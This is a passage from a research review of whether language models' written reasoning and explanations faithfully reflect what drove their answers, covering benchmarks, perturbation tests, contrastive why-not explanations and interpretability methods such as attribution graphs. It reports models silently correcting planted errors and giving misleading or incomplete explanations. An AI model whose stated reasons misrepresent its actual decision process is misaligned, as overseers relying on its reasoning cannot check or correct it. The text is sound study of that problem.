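where χ is 1 if a run is stance-consistent and 0 if it isn't. κ is 1 if the model's new reasoning or answer supports a different option from the one in the first run, and 0 otherwise.

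Suppose that a model first argues for "waterfall" in the river question and chooses it. The planted argument is that a person on a bridge could hold the cup out over the water, so the answer is "bridge". Read literally, the formula gives these results:

| What the model does next | χ (second run) | κ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers "bridge" | 1 | 1 | Faithful |
| Keeps arguing for "bridge" but answers "waterfall" without explanation | 0 | 1 | Unfaithful |
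| Ignores the argument, reasons afresh and answers "waterfall" | 0 | 0 | Unfaithful |
| Points out the mistake and returns to "waterfall" | 1 | 0 | Unfaithful |

The last result is hard to defend, because a model that openly corrects an error has taken the reasoning into account. The third is also debatable. A reader would see an unexplained reversal, but the model's new reasoning may well have led to its answer.

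The benchmark has 7,186 items in seven tasks, including maths, coding and legal questions. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the flawed arguments and judged which option each part of a response supported. Its judgements closely matched those of human annotators. Han, Lee and Do counted only the cases where the planted argument opposed the tested model's original reasoning, which made up 73% of cases overall.

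Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the responses were unfaithful by this measure. The share of faithful responses ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. It averaged 70.2% on legal questions, 28.1% on maths and 24.2% on code. Most failures came from inconsistency in the second run. Han, Lee and Do attribute the low scores on maths and code to models silently correcting the planted error.

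Silent correction is a problem for anyone who relies on the written reasoning to check an answer. But models that are easy to mislead also score higher, so a low score could partly mean that a model recovers well from errors. Adding reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers lowered the score of MiMo-7B from 60.1% to 46.3% and Olmo-3-7B from 61.4% to 50.9%. The extra training may have made the written reasoning less important to the answer, or made the models better at recovering from errors.

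When Han, Lee and Do controlled for model and task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. This is another reason to distrust faithfulness scores that track correctness, such as XplainLLM's debugger-score.

### Adding a word to the question

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether an answer depends on the written reasoning from whether the explanation discloses what drove the answer. The planted arguments test dependence. To test disclosure, the researchers change the question and check whether the explanation mentions the change.

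In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model must choose the reason. It chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". When the experimenter adds the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model switches to "to take credit". Nothing else changed, so "secretly" must have caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. An explanation that still describes Jordan as a generous colleague would be unfaithful.

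Checking only the words that change an answer would give full marks to a model that mentions every added word. Cheah and colleagues therefore also include words that change nothing, and measure the correlation between influence (whether the word changed the answer) and mention (whether the explanation includes it). Suppose that 50 of 100 added words change the answer, and that the explanations mention 40 of these and 10 of the others. The correlation is then

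(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

A model that mentioned all 100 words, or none of them, would score 0.

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, rewarding explanations that mentioned an influential word or left out an uninfluential one. For randomly added words, the scores rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The researchers also tested opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, but the paper reports the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for two training methods, so at least one pair may be an error.

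The other method trained the models to output yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their answer. They learned to do this moderately well, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552 for random words. But when these models explained their answers, they often gave generic replies, such as that the word had not affected the decision. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence without learning to include it in an explanation.

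The test detects mentions crudely, by searching for forms of the added word, so it would miss an explanation that says Jordan hid the good deed and accept one that merely repeats the question. Before training, Cheah and colleagues also determined which words were influential, and they did not update this as the models changed, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in the answers rather than from better explanations.

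### Replacing one reasoning step

*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) replaces one step of a model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact, has the model rewrite the rest, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. The replacements come from a collection of about 250,000 sentences based on Wikidata triples and 100,000 sums. A program picks a fact from roughly the same field as the step but otherwise as different from it as possible. The model is then told to rewrite the fact in the style of the step and make it contradict the step.

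The score for step *i* is

s_i = ln P(a | q, r) − ln P(a | q, r′)

where *a* is the original answer, *q* the question, *r* the original reasoning and *r′* the reasoning with the replaced step and its new continuation. If the replacement lowers the probability of "waterfall" from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is ln 0.90 − ln 0.30, or about 1.10. Raising *e* to that power gives 3, so the answer has become three times less likely. If the probability stays at 0.90, the score is 0.

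Swaroop and colleagues then trained three models on runs in which a replacement had made the original answer less likely. The training covered only the text after the replaced step, so the models learned to continue from an odd step without learning to produce one. These are the results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

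| Model and test set | Score without LIFT | Score with LIFT | Accuracy without LIFT | Accuracy with LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 | 87% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 | 90% | 90% |

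Replacing a step on StrategyQA hardly affected the answer without LIFT, but with LIFT it made Mistral-7B's answer about half as likely on average. This comparison may exaggerate the gain because the models without LIFT were trained on final answers alone, which could have taught them to rely less on their reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with Mistral-7B's nine-point loss on GSM8K.

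One of their example questions is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. The question includes the information that funerals are sombre and raves are energetic. Qwen3-4B originally gave four sensible steps, each scoring 0.000. After LIFT, it gave three similar steps scoring about 3, which means that replacing any one of them made the correct answer about 20 times less likely.

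Swaroop and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that the model had chosen its answer before writing the reasoning. That may be right, but the explanation could still be faithful in the sense of disclosure. The model may have answered "yes" because funerals are sombre, relying on the statement in the question rather than its own repetition of it. It is also unclear whether the trained model is better, since an irrelevant sentence can now make it abandon an answer that the question makes obvious.

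### Testing an explanation made of triples

Swaroop and colleagues use triples only as a source of replacement facts, but the same procedure could test an explanation that consists of triples. Suppose that a model answers the World Series question by first writing two triples:

- (1946 World Series, champion, St. Louis Cardinals)
- (St. Louis Cardinals, home stadium, Busch Stadium)

The experimenter changes the champion in the first triple to the Boston Red Sox, deletes everything after that triple and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the triple, it should answer Fenway Park, the Red Sox's stadium.

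Replacing the team is more informative than inserting an irrelevant fact, because the replacement should lead to a particular new answer. If the probability of "Busch Stadium" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is 1.10 whether the lost probability goes to Fenway Park or is spread over unrelated places. Only a shift to Fenway Park is good evidence that the model used the team to find the stadium. The experimenter should also ask the model separately where the Red Sox play, since a model that can't answer this could fail the test for that reason.

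The model may correct the false triple. That run would be weak evidence for or against the explanation's faithfulness, because a true triple might still influence the model in normal use.

This version of the test works only if the triples come before the answer, because editing an explanation produced after the answer cannot change that answer. XplainLLM's explanations come after the answer, so the experimenter would have to change the question or the retrieved subgraph instead.

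### Predicting what the model will do

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. There are two reasons to expect explanations to fail this test. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model writes explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how that process works. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer being explained.

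The results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues gave 18 models short descriptions from real datasets, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Five other models then predicted the judgement on a second case that differed in one or two features, both with and without the explanation. The measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

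NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% accurate with it, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help in this way, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues also tested explanations from other models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Own explanations had a smaller advantage in the other four families, but it was always statistically significant. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of the gain is not evidence of self-knowledge.

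About 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on which model wrote them, were also highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the second case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Under the stated principle it should have gone straight again, whereas a preference for saving the women fits both choices.

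Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations and reached a less favourable conclusion. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names apparently caused the error, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from an explanation of the arithmetic.

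They also asked models directly whether removing a cue would change their answer. Before training on such questions, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, whether or not the cue had mattered, while Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no. Training improved both, but a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data, so this test showed no sign of special self-knowledge.

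Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations, which helped weak predicting models but misled strong ones because their specific claims were often wrong. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. A model judging heart disease probably uses the symptoms that a sensible explanation would mention, whereas Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for behaviour with less obvious causes. Self-explanations may therefore be least reliable when the causes of a model's behaviour aren't obvious, which is when developers most need them.

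Making explanations more convincing can make them less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain their answers by editing the input so that the answer would change. Prompting the models to pick out the evidence first made their explanations more like human ones but less faithful.

### Consistency and inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs under different inputs. A model might produce its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree, or it might use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. When they ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave widely different results, which is hard to explain if they all measure one property.

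Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns. In the river question, "upright cup" might contribute most to the answer while "sunny day" contributes most to the explanation. That mismatch would lower the score even if the explanation sounded reasonable. They consider this a step closer to the model's workings, but say that it too measures self-consistency.

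Han, Lee and Do defend using a model's behaviour as a stand-in for its computation, arguing that a complete account of the computation would be incomprehensible. They accept that their results do not reveal the computation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) also treats existing measures as proxies.

The objection is strongest against tests that only compare statements. Changing the input shows more than whether outputs agree. If adding "secretly" reliably changes the answer, the word has a causal effect on it, whatever happens inside the model. That may be enough for a user who wants to know which facts would change an answer.

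The explanation mentions "secretly", but the model could have learned to mention such words without drawing on whatever process changed its answer. Such an explanation might pass every test on familiar questions and fail on new ones. Checking for this requires evidence from inside the model. For example, *NeuroFaith* (2025) measures whether the concepts in an explanation affect the model's internal processing, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) examines whether a self-report and the behaviour it describes share an internal cause.

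## Testing the reasons a model gives for rejecting an option

Cheah and colleagues added "secretly" to a question to test a model's reasons for the answer it chose. Models also give reasons for rejecting the other options. These why-not explanations need their own test, because a good reason for choosing one option can be an equally good reason for choosing another.

### Reasons that separate two options

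A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this and not that?" "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a reasonable explanation of why Elmo drank something, but *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that it doesn't explain why he drank water and not tea, which would also have helped with his thirst. "Because he hates tea" explains that choice. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that a good contrastive explanation must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the alternative.

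For a language model, this difference shows up in the gap between two options' scores. Under a softmax, that gap alone sets the ratio between their probabilities:

P(waterfall) / P(bridge) = exp(s_waterfall − s_bridge)

Anything that raises both scores equally leaves the ratio unchanged, so a faithful why-not explanation has to account for the gap between the scores. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) measure how much a part of the input contributes to this gap by removing that part and subtracting its effect on one option's score from its effect on the other's.

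Suppose that two phrases in the river question have these effects on the scores, and that nothing else matters:

| Phrase | Waterfall | Bridge | Pebble | Waterfall over bridge | Waterfall over pebble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "on a river" | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "catch water" | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Waterfall is then about 3.7 times as likely as bridge and 16 times as likely as pebble. "On a river" has the largest effect on waterfall's score, so an ordinary explanation would list it first. But it helps explain only why the model rejected pebble, not why it rejected bridge, so each rejected option may need a different reason.

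Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, found this pattern in a version of RoBERTa-large that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They removed the information about whether the first sentence contained all the main words of the second. When the model had answered "follows", this lowered the probability of "follows" by 0.433 relative to "neither" but by only 0.006 relative to "contradicts". Shared words therefore explain much better why the model rejected "neither" than why it rejected "contradicts". The method removes only information that a simple linear rule can detect, so the words might still have had some less direct influence.

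*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explained ordinary mistakes this way, asking why a model preferred a wrong token to one that would have led to a correct answer. In one case, the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma despite a prompt forbidding them. The word "commas" in the prompt counted against the comma in a larger Qwen3 model, but not in this one. On average, masking about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to make a model stop choosing its wrong token. But many maths mistakes remained unexplained, and only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the test, had a suitable pair of tokens to compare.

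### XplainLLM's why-not step

Chen and colleagues could have taken the gaps between the options' scores from XplainLLM's combined model, but they gave the writing model only the why-choose text and the rejected options. These inputs don't show whether "disinterest" came a close second to "unfeeling" or had almost no chance, and a faithful explanation would be quite different in those two cases.

The reason-elements don't supply the missing information, because each instance has a single ranked list rather than one for each option. Even if "enraged" raised the score of "unfeeling", it may have raised the score of "being mean" more.

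In the "unfeeling" instance, the objection to "being mean" would also rule out the chosen answer, because "delay", "abiogenesis" and "helpable" don't suggest a lack of feeling any more than they suggest malice. The writing model said of "disinterest" that the explained model "likely found stronger connections" to a lack of feeling. That is a claim about the difference between two scores, but the writing model had seen neither score.

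XplainLLM's questionnaire was unlikely to reveal this problem. Its guidance let raters call an explanation complete if it covered every answer choice and left nothing unexplained, and a text with a sensible sentence about each option can easily give that impression.

### KACE and explanations written before the answer

An earlier method that also uses ConceptNet ties its why-not explanations more closely to the model. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *KACE*, explain models that do the same sentence-comparison task as the one Jacovi and colleagues studied. The method has four steps:

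1. A trained network picks out the key phrases in the two sentences.
2. A program replaces some of them with broader or narrower terms, runs the explained model again, and keeps changed sentences that receive a different label.
3. The program retrieves ConceptNet facts and dictionary definitions for the key phrases.
4. One language model writes why the original label fits, and another writes why a different label does not.

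The second step gives the writing models an example of what would have changed the explained model's decision. XplainLLM's writing model gets nothing comparable. Even with such an example, the finished explanation can miss the difference.

One example pairs a sentence about a woman and a young child making clay sculptures with one about a man and a woman painting on canvas. The label is "contradiction". The explanation for why it is not "neutral" is that making sculptures out of clay is a type of art, which would be just as true if the label were "neutral". In the changed sentence, a child and a woman make something. The method treats this as neutral, although it follows from the sentence about sculptures.

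Two people rated 100 of the explanations from *KACE* and gave them an average quality score of 90.5%, compared with 88.5% for the better of two earlier methods. Adding the explanations to BERT-large's input raised its accuracy from 91.1% to 91.9%. Accuracy was still 91.6% without the changed sentences, so it hardly depends on the step that connects the explanation to the model's behaviour. The paper concludes that contrastive explanations provide more faithful information, but neither the ratings nor the accuracy figures measure faithfulness.

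A follow-up by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), *Distinguish Before Answer*, applies the idea to CommonsenseQA. A language model turns ConceptNet triples and definitions into a comparison of the options, which the question-answering model reads before it answers. A single model reached 87.4% accuracy. Since the comparison is part of the input, someone could edit it and see whether the answer changes, but the evaluation mainly measures accuracy. The researchers trained the model that writes the comparisons partly on ECQA, which they describe as having explanations both for and against the options. XplainLLM's comparison of datasets lists ECQA as having no why-not explanations, which appears to be an error.

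### Adding the fact that was missing

A model often rejects an option because its description lacks some fact. An experimenter can test that reason by adding the fact and asking again, as Rastogi (2026) did in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*

The questions came from 2WikiMultihopQA and require several facts from Wikipedia. Each option had a short profile. The model picked an option, then had to name one it had ruled out and say what was missing from that option's profile. In a pilot with 40 questions and three models, the models gave a contrastive reason for 20.8% of the questions without being asked and for 72.5% when asked. Accuracy was about 68% in both cases.

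Asking a model to reject options can also change its answers. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), models that answer questions about images had to reject three options and accept the fourth. All of them became less accurate, and their reasons were typically plausible but not consistently based on the image or text. Reasons obtained this way explain a different decision from the one the model would normally make.

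One of Rastogi's questions is which of two films, *The Hole* or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six films. Its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, was that the profile did not mention the director's death.

Rastogi took a sentence about a director who died in 2010 from another film's profile, changed its subject to *The Hole in the Wall*, and added it to that film's profile. The edited sentence is false, but the model's only stated reason for rejecting the film was that its profile lacked this kind of information. The model then changed its answer to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the added sentence.

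This switch alone doesn't show that the date mattered, because any added sentence might have drawn attention to the film. Rastogi therefore also tried an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, which described the film as a season of Chilean football. Both sentences also went, in separate runs, into the profile of *The Subterraneans*, a third option that the model had not mentioned:

| Added sentence | Added to *The Hole in the Wall* | Added to *The Subterraneans* |
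|---|---|---|
| Director's death | Switches to *The Hole in the Wall* | Keeps *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Chilean football | Keeps *Nootrukku Nooru* | Keeps *Nootrukku Nooru* |

The model also gave the same answer when Rastogi changed nothing. Each run was a new conversation, so the model's earlier objection was not in its input and could not have influenced the answer.

On this question, the stated reason did predict what would change the answer, but it was incomplete. A much better reason to reject *The Hole in the Wall* is that it is not one of the two films in the question. The model's explanation omitted this fact, which also did not prevent the model from switching its answer.

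### Mixed results

The main experiment had three parts. Part A tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 387 four-option questions. Part B tested three other models on 314 four-option questions, and Part C tested Part A's models on 563 six-option questions.

For each comparison, Rastogi counted the questions where only one of two edits made the model choose the edited option. In Part A, only the named fact did so for 25 questions and only the irrelevant sentence for seven, which gives an odds ratio of 25/7, or 3.57. With twelve comparisons, some may look significant by luck, so Rastogi adjusted the p-values with the Holm correction. These are the odds ratios, with the corrected p-values in brackets:

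| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | 3.57 (0.021) | 1.67 (1.00) | 2.13 (0.149) |
| Named fact against irrelevant sentence, at the third option | 2.83 (0.243) | 3.25 (0.245) | 4.40 (0.017) |
| Rejected option against third option, with the named fact | 1.89 (0.243) | 0.83 (1.00) | 2.04 (0.035) |
| Rejected option against third option, with the irrelevant sentence | 2.11 (0.349) | 1.22 (1.00) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

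The result of 3.57 is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered, and it remained significant without correction when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But the effect was small in absolute terms, since the two sentences led to different outcomes on only 32 of about 380 questions. Across all three parts, the models switched to the rejected option on only 59 of the 594 questions about the order of events where the added fact was a date.

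If a model keeps its answer after the missing date is added, its stated reason may still be true. The date may have been one of several things that counted against the film, so adding it made the film a stronger candidate but didn't change the answer.

Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to compare the effects of adding the two sentences to the third option in Part A. If a model objects to films with no information about the director's death, adding that information should help any such film, including one the model hasn't mentioned. Only the named fact worked on 17 questions, and only the irrelevant sentence worked on six. This difference fits the prediction but was not significant after correction (p = 0.243). The same comparison was significant in Part C, but only because of Mistral-7B.

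The strongest result did not depend on the sentence's topic. In Part C, the irrelevant sentence alone made the model switch to the rejected option on 36 questions and to the third option on nine. An experiment that compared only the named fact at these two places could therefore have attributed to the stated reason an effect that almost any sentence might have had.

One possible explanation is that models tend to name their second choice as the option they ruled out, and a small change can move a second choice into first place. Before any edit, the rejected option's probability in Part C averaged 0.140, and the third option's averaged 0.060. Among 87 questions where the two probabilities were closer together, Rastogi found eight switches against one, again in the same direction. Nearly all of these questions came from Llama-3.1-8B, so the result is not conclusive.

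The effect of location also depends on how one measures the choice. Rastogi had the models answer with a single letter and recorded each letter's probability. By this measure, the irrelevant sentence in Part C helped the third option slightly more than the rejected one, the opposite of what the written answers showed. In the film example, the probability of *The Hole in the Wall* rose from 0.055 to 0.079 with the named fact and to 0.089 with the irrelevant sentence, although only the named fact changed the written answer. Rastogi tested three explanations for the disagreement and found support for none. The two measures agreed, however, on the direction of every comparison between the named fact and the irrelevant sentence.

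Even those comparisons have a weakness, because one sentence can be stranger than the other. For example, a sentence that calls a film a football season is stranger than one about a director's death. On the third of questions where the two sentences were most alike in fluency, Part A's odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant, even without correction. Rastogi concludes that the experiment puts bounds on any effect of the named fact but does not show that there is one, and that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

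### Complaints about facts that were there

About 32% of the specific rejections named a defect that the profile did not have. For example, a model might reject a profile for lacking a date of death when the profile gave one. A reader can find these errors by checking the profile, without rerunning the model.

A false complaint can still be faithful, since the model may have overlooked the date and rejected the option for that reason. A true complaint can also be unfaithful, because a model can know a good reason for rejecting an option without using it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on descriptions that fitted two scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out. The models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, they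 answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. So when a model gives a true reason for a correct rejection, its knowledge of that fact is not evidence that the fact influenced the choice.

### An error in reading the answers

Rastogi's program used fixed text rules to identify the model's choice in each answer. In 17.1% of the responses where a separate rule could establish the choice, an early version instead recorded an option that the model had rejected. In the film example, the response to the irrelevant sentence opened with *Nootrukku Nooru* and then rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, but the program recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice.

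This kind of error is especially harmful here because it counts a repeated rejection as a switch. With the faulty rule, six of the twelve comparisons would have been significant instead of four. The corrected rule agreed with the separate rule on all 10,038 responses checked.

Other errors remain in the data. A rule for finding complaints about parentage searched for "son" and also matched "person" and "Johnson", so it misclassified 112 of 127 questions. In 15.7% of the questions, the model only ranked the rejected option lower, without identifying anything as missing. When these questions are excluded, the named fact in Part C no longer has a significantly larger effect at the rejected option than at the third option.

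The tests also cover a narrow range of models and questions. All six models are open and have 14 billion parameters or fewer. They come from only about three families, because all three in Part B are versions of Qwen or build on it. Far larger current models might use missing facts more consistently, or ignore a false sentence that a small model accepts. Four kinds of fact (birth dates, death dates, parents and directors) account for 98% of the questions.

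### Adding a missing triple

The same test could work on triples. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful template for this by explaining conclusions drawn from a store of facts and rules. In its example, the rules lead to an interview for Alice but not for Bob. Both have published, but only Alice has published in a journal, and only she has funding. The explanation separates what the two have in common from what Bob lacks, and adding what he lacks would get him an interview.

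A why-not explanation based on a knowledge graph could have the same two parts. For the river question, the shared part might be that waterfalls and bridges are both found on rivers. The difference might be that only waterfall has a triple connecting it to falling water. If the model rejected bridge because of that difference, adding such a triple to bridge or deleting the one attached to waterfall should narrow the gap between the two answers.

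Measuring the gap would also detect reasons that matter without being decisive. Suppose waterfall has a probability of 0.60 and bridge 0.20, so the gap is ln(0.60/0.20), or 1.10. Adding the missing triple to bridge changes the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.35, and the gap falls by 0.85 to 0.25. Adding an irrelevant triple instead changes them to 0.58 and 0.22, and the gap falls by 0.13. The model answers "waterfall" in all three cases, but the missing triple mattered more than the irrelevant one. Because Rastogi's two measures disagreed, an experimenter should also record the written answers.

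Triples make it easier to match the controls. For example, the added triple could be (bridge, RelatedTo, falling water) and the control (bridge, RelatedTo, violin), which has the same form and relation. This control is particularly important for a combined model that may only count links. If both triples narrow the gap equally, the model is probably responding to the extra link and not to falling water. A program can also look up whether a relation is already present instead of searching a text for words such as "son".

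Added facts can contradict existing ones, and Koopmann and colleagues list such conflicts as part of the explanation. For example, Rastogi's sentence about the director's death implied that someone called Rollin directed *The Hole in the Wall*, although the profile listed Maxwell Karger as the director. In a graph, the experimenter could avoid this conflict by attaching a date of death directly to Karger.

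XplainLLM's why-not explanations would be hard to test in this way, because they seldom name a missing fact. For example, no triple corresponds to the "emotional complexity" that supposedly ruled out "negligence". The writing model would first have to be given the facts and scores for each rejected option, so that it could name a specific difference that a tester could add or remove.

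## Looking for the chain of facts inside the model

When a language model answers from memory, the prompt contains no triples for an experimenter to edit. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A knowledge graph offers an obvious explanation in two triples, (Dallas, located in, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin). It is faithful only if the model used Texas as a step toward Austin. The model may instead have used a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which often appear together in text. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which route it took.

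### Tracing the route from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied this example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their company, Anthropic (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between the words of the prompt, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each word. The MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

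Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained another network to imitate the MLPs. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), calls this network a cross-layer transcoder. It has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers label a feature by reading texts in which it is active. If those texts are all about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

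The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers add an error term to make up the difference:

MLP output = output rebuilt from features + error

If one number in the MLP's output is 10 and the features account for 8, the error is 2. No one can interpret the error, and it changes from prompt to prompt. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns. The error term guarantees that the resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

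An attribution graph shows how the replacement model reached its output. Each link has a number for how much one feature directly raised or lowered another. These numbers are easy to compute because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, fixing the attention patterns and a few other quantities makes the direct effects between features linear. For example, if a feature adds 0.5 to another for each unit of its own activation, an activation of 3 adds 1.5. The researchers then drop the weakest nodes and links and group similar features by hand.

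In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group the researchers named "say a capital". Both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skip "Texas".

### How an attribution graph differs from a knowledge graph

The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin looks much the same in both kinds of graph, but it means different things:

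| | Knowledge graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Node | An entity, such as Texas | A feature, or a group of features, active on this prompt |
| Link | A named relation, such as capital | A number for how much one feature raised or lowered another |
| Scope | Facts about the world | One model's answer to one prompt |
| What makes a link wrong | The fact is false | The model did not work that way |

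If a model wrongly placed Dallas in Oklahoma and answered "Oklahoma City", a link from Dallas to Oklahoma would be an error in a knowledge graph but correct in an attribution graph.

The nodes don't match exactly either. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas, which is narrower than the entity Texas.

Relations are the hardest part of a knowledge graph to match to an attribution graph. "Capital" is a named link between Texas and Austin in the knowledge graph, but a group of features in the attribution graph, where links have no names. An arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" shows that the first activated the second. The arrow alone doesn't show that the model represented Dallas as being *in* Texas, which an explanation made of triples would also claim.

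### Replacing Texas with California

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model named something other than a capital.

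Their most informative test replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model can use the state to find the capital. The prompt still said Dallas, so a model relying only on a link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to name California's capital. Damage to the model could cause a wrong answer, but it would be unlikely to cause this one. The test is still somewhat artificial, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values. Some replacements that were not US states also needed a stronger intervention before the answer changed.

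Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude's internals, but several groups have built versions of the method for open models, which Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar two-step route in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the model's own neurons, which avoids the transcoder and its error term.

The same four researchers automated the analysis in *ADAG* (2026). Their program sorted the neurons into 64 groups and set one group at a time to zero. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. When a group for capital cities was removed, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, which suggests that it still identified the state but did not go on to the capital. Of these experiments,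 this one comes closest to removing a relation while leaving the entity in place.

"Austin" remained the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group. The shortcut may explain this, or other groups may also have carried information about Texas. Setting most groups to zero had little effect, which may mean that they didn't matter or that other groups could compensate for their absence.

The labels on such groups are also explanations that can be tested. *ADAG* tested them by having one language model describe each group and another predict the group's behavior from the description. On eight groups that people had selected, the model's descriptions were about as good as an expert's for predicting which words activated a group (average correlations of 0.77 for the model and 0.78 for the expert). They were better for predicting the group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65), although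 the model that wrote them had 20 attempts per group. XplainLLM's explanations were not tested in this way.

### Activation patching

Researchers can also change a model's internal state without finding features first. In activation patching, they copy part of the state from one run into another. With the Dallas and Oakland questions, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the Oakland question and save its activations, which are the numbers each layer produces at each word.
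2. Run it on the Dallas question and record the probability of "Austin".
3. Run the Dallas question again, but at one layer and one word, overwrite the activations with those from the Oakland run.
4. Let the remaining layers continue, and record the probabilities of "Austin" and "Sacramento".
5. Repeat this for other layers and words.

The effect of patching word *i* at layer *l* is

effect(i, l) = P(Austin, normal run) − P(Austin, patched run)

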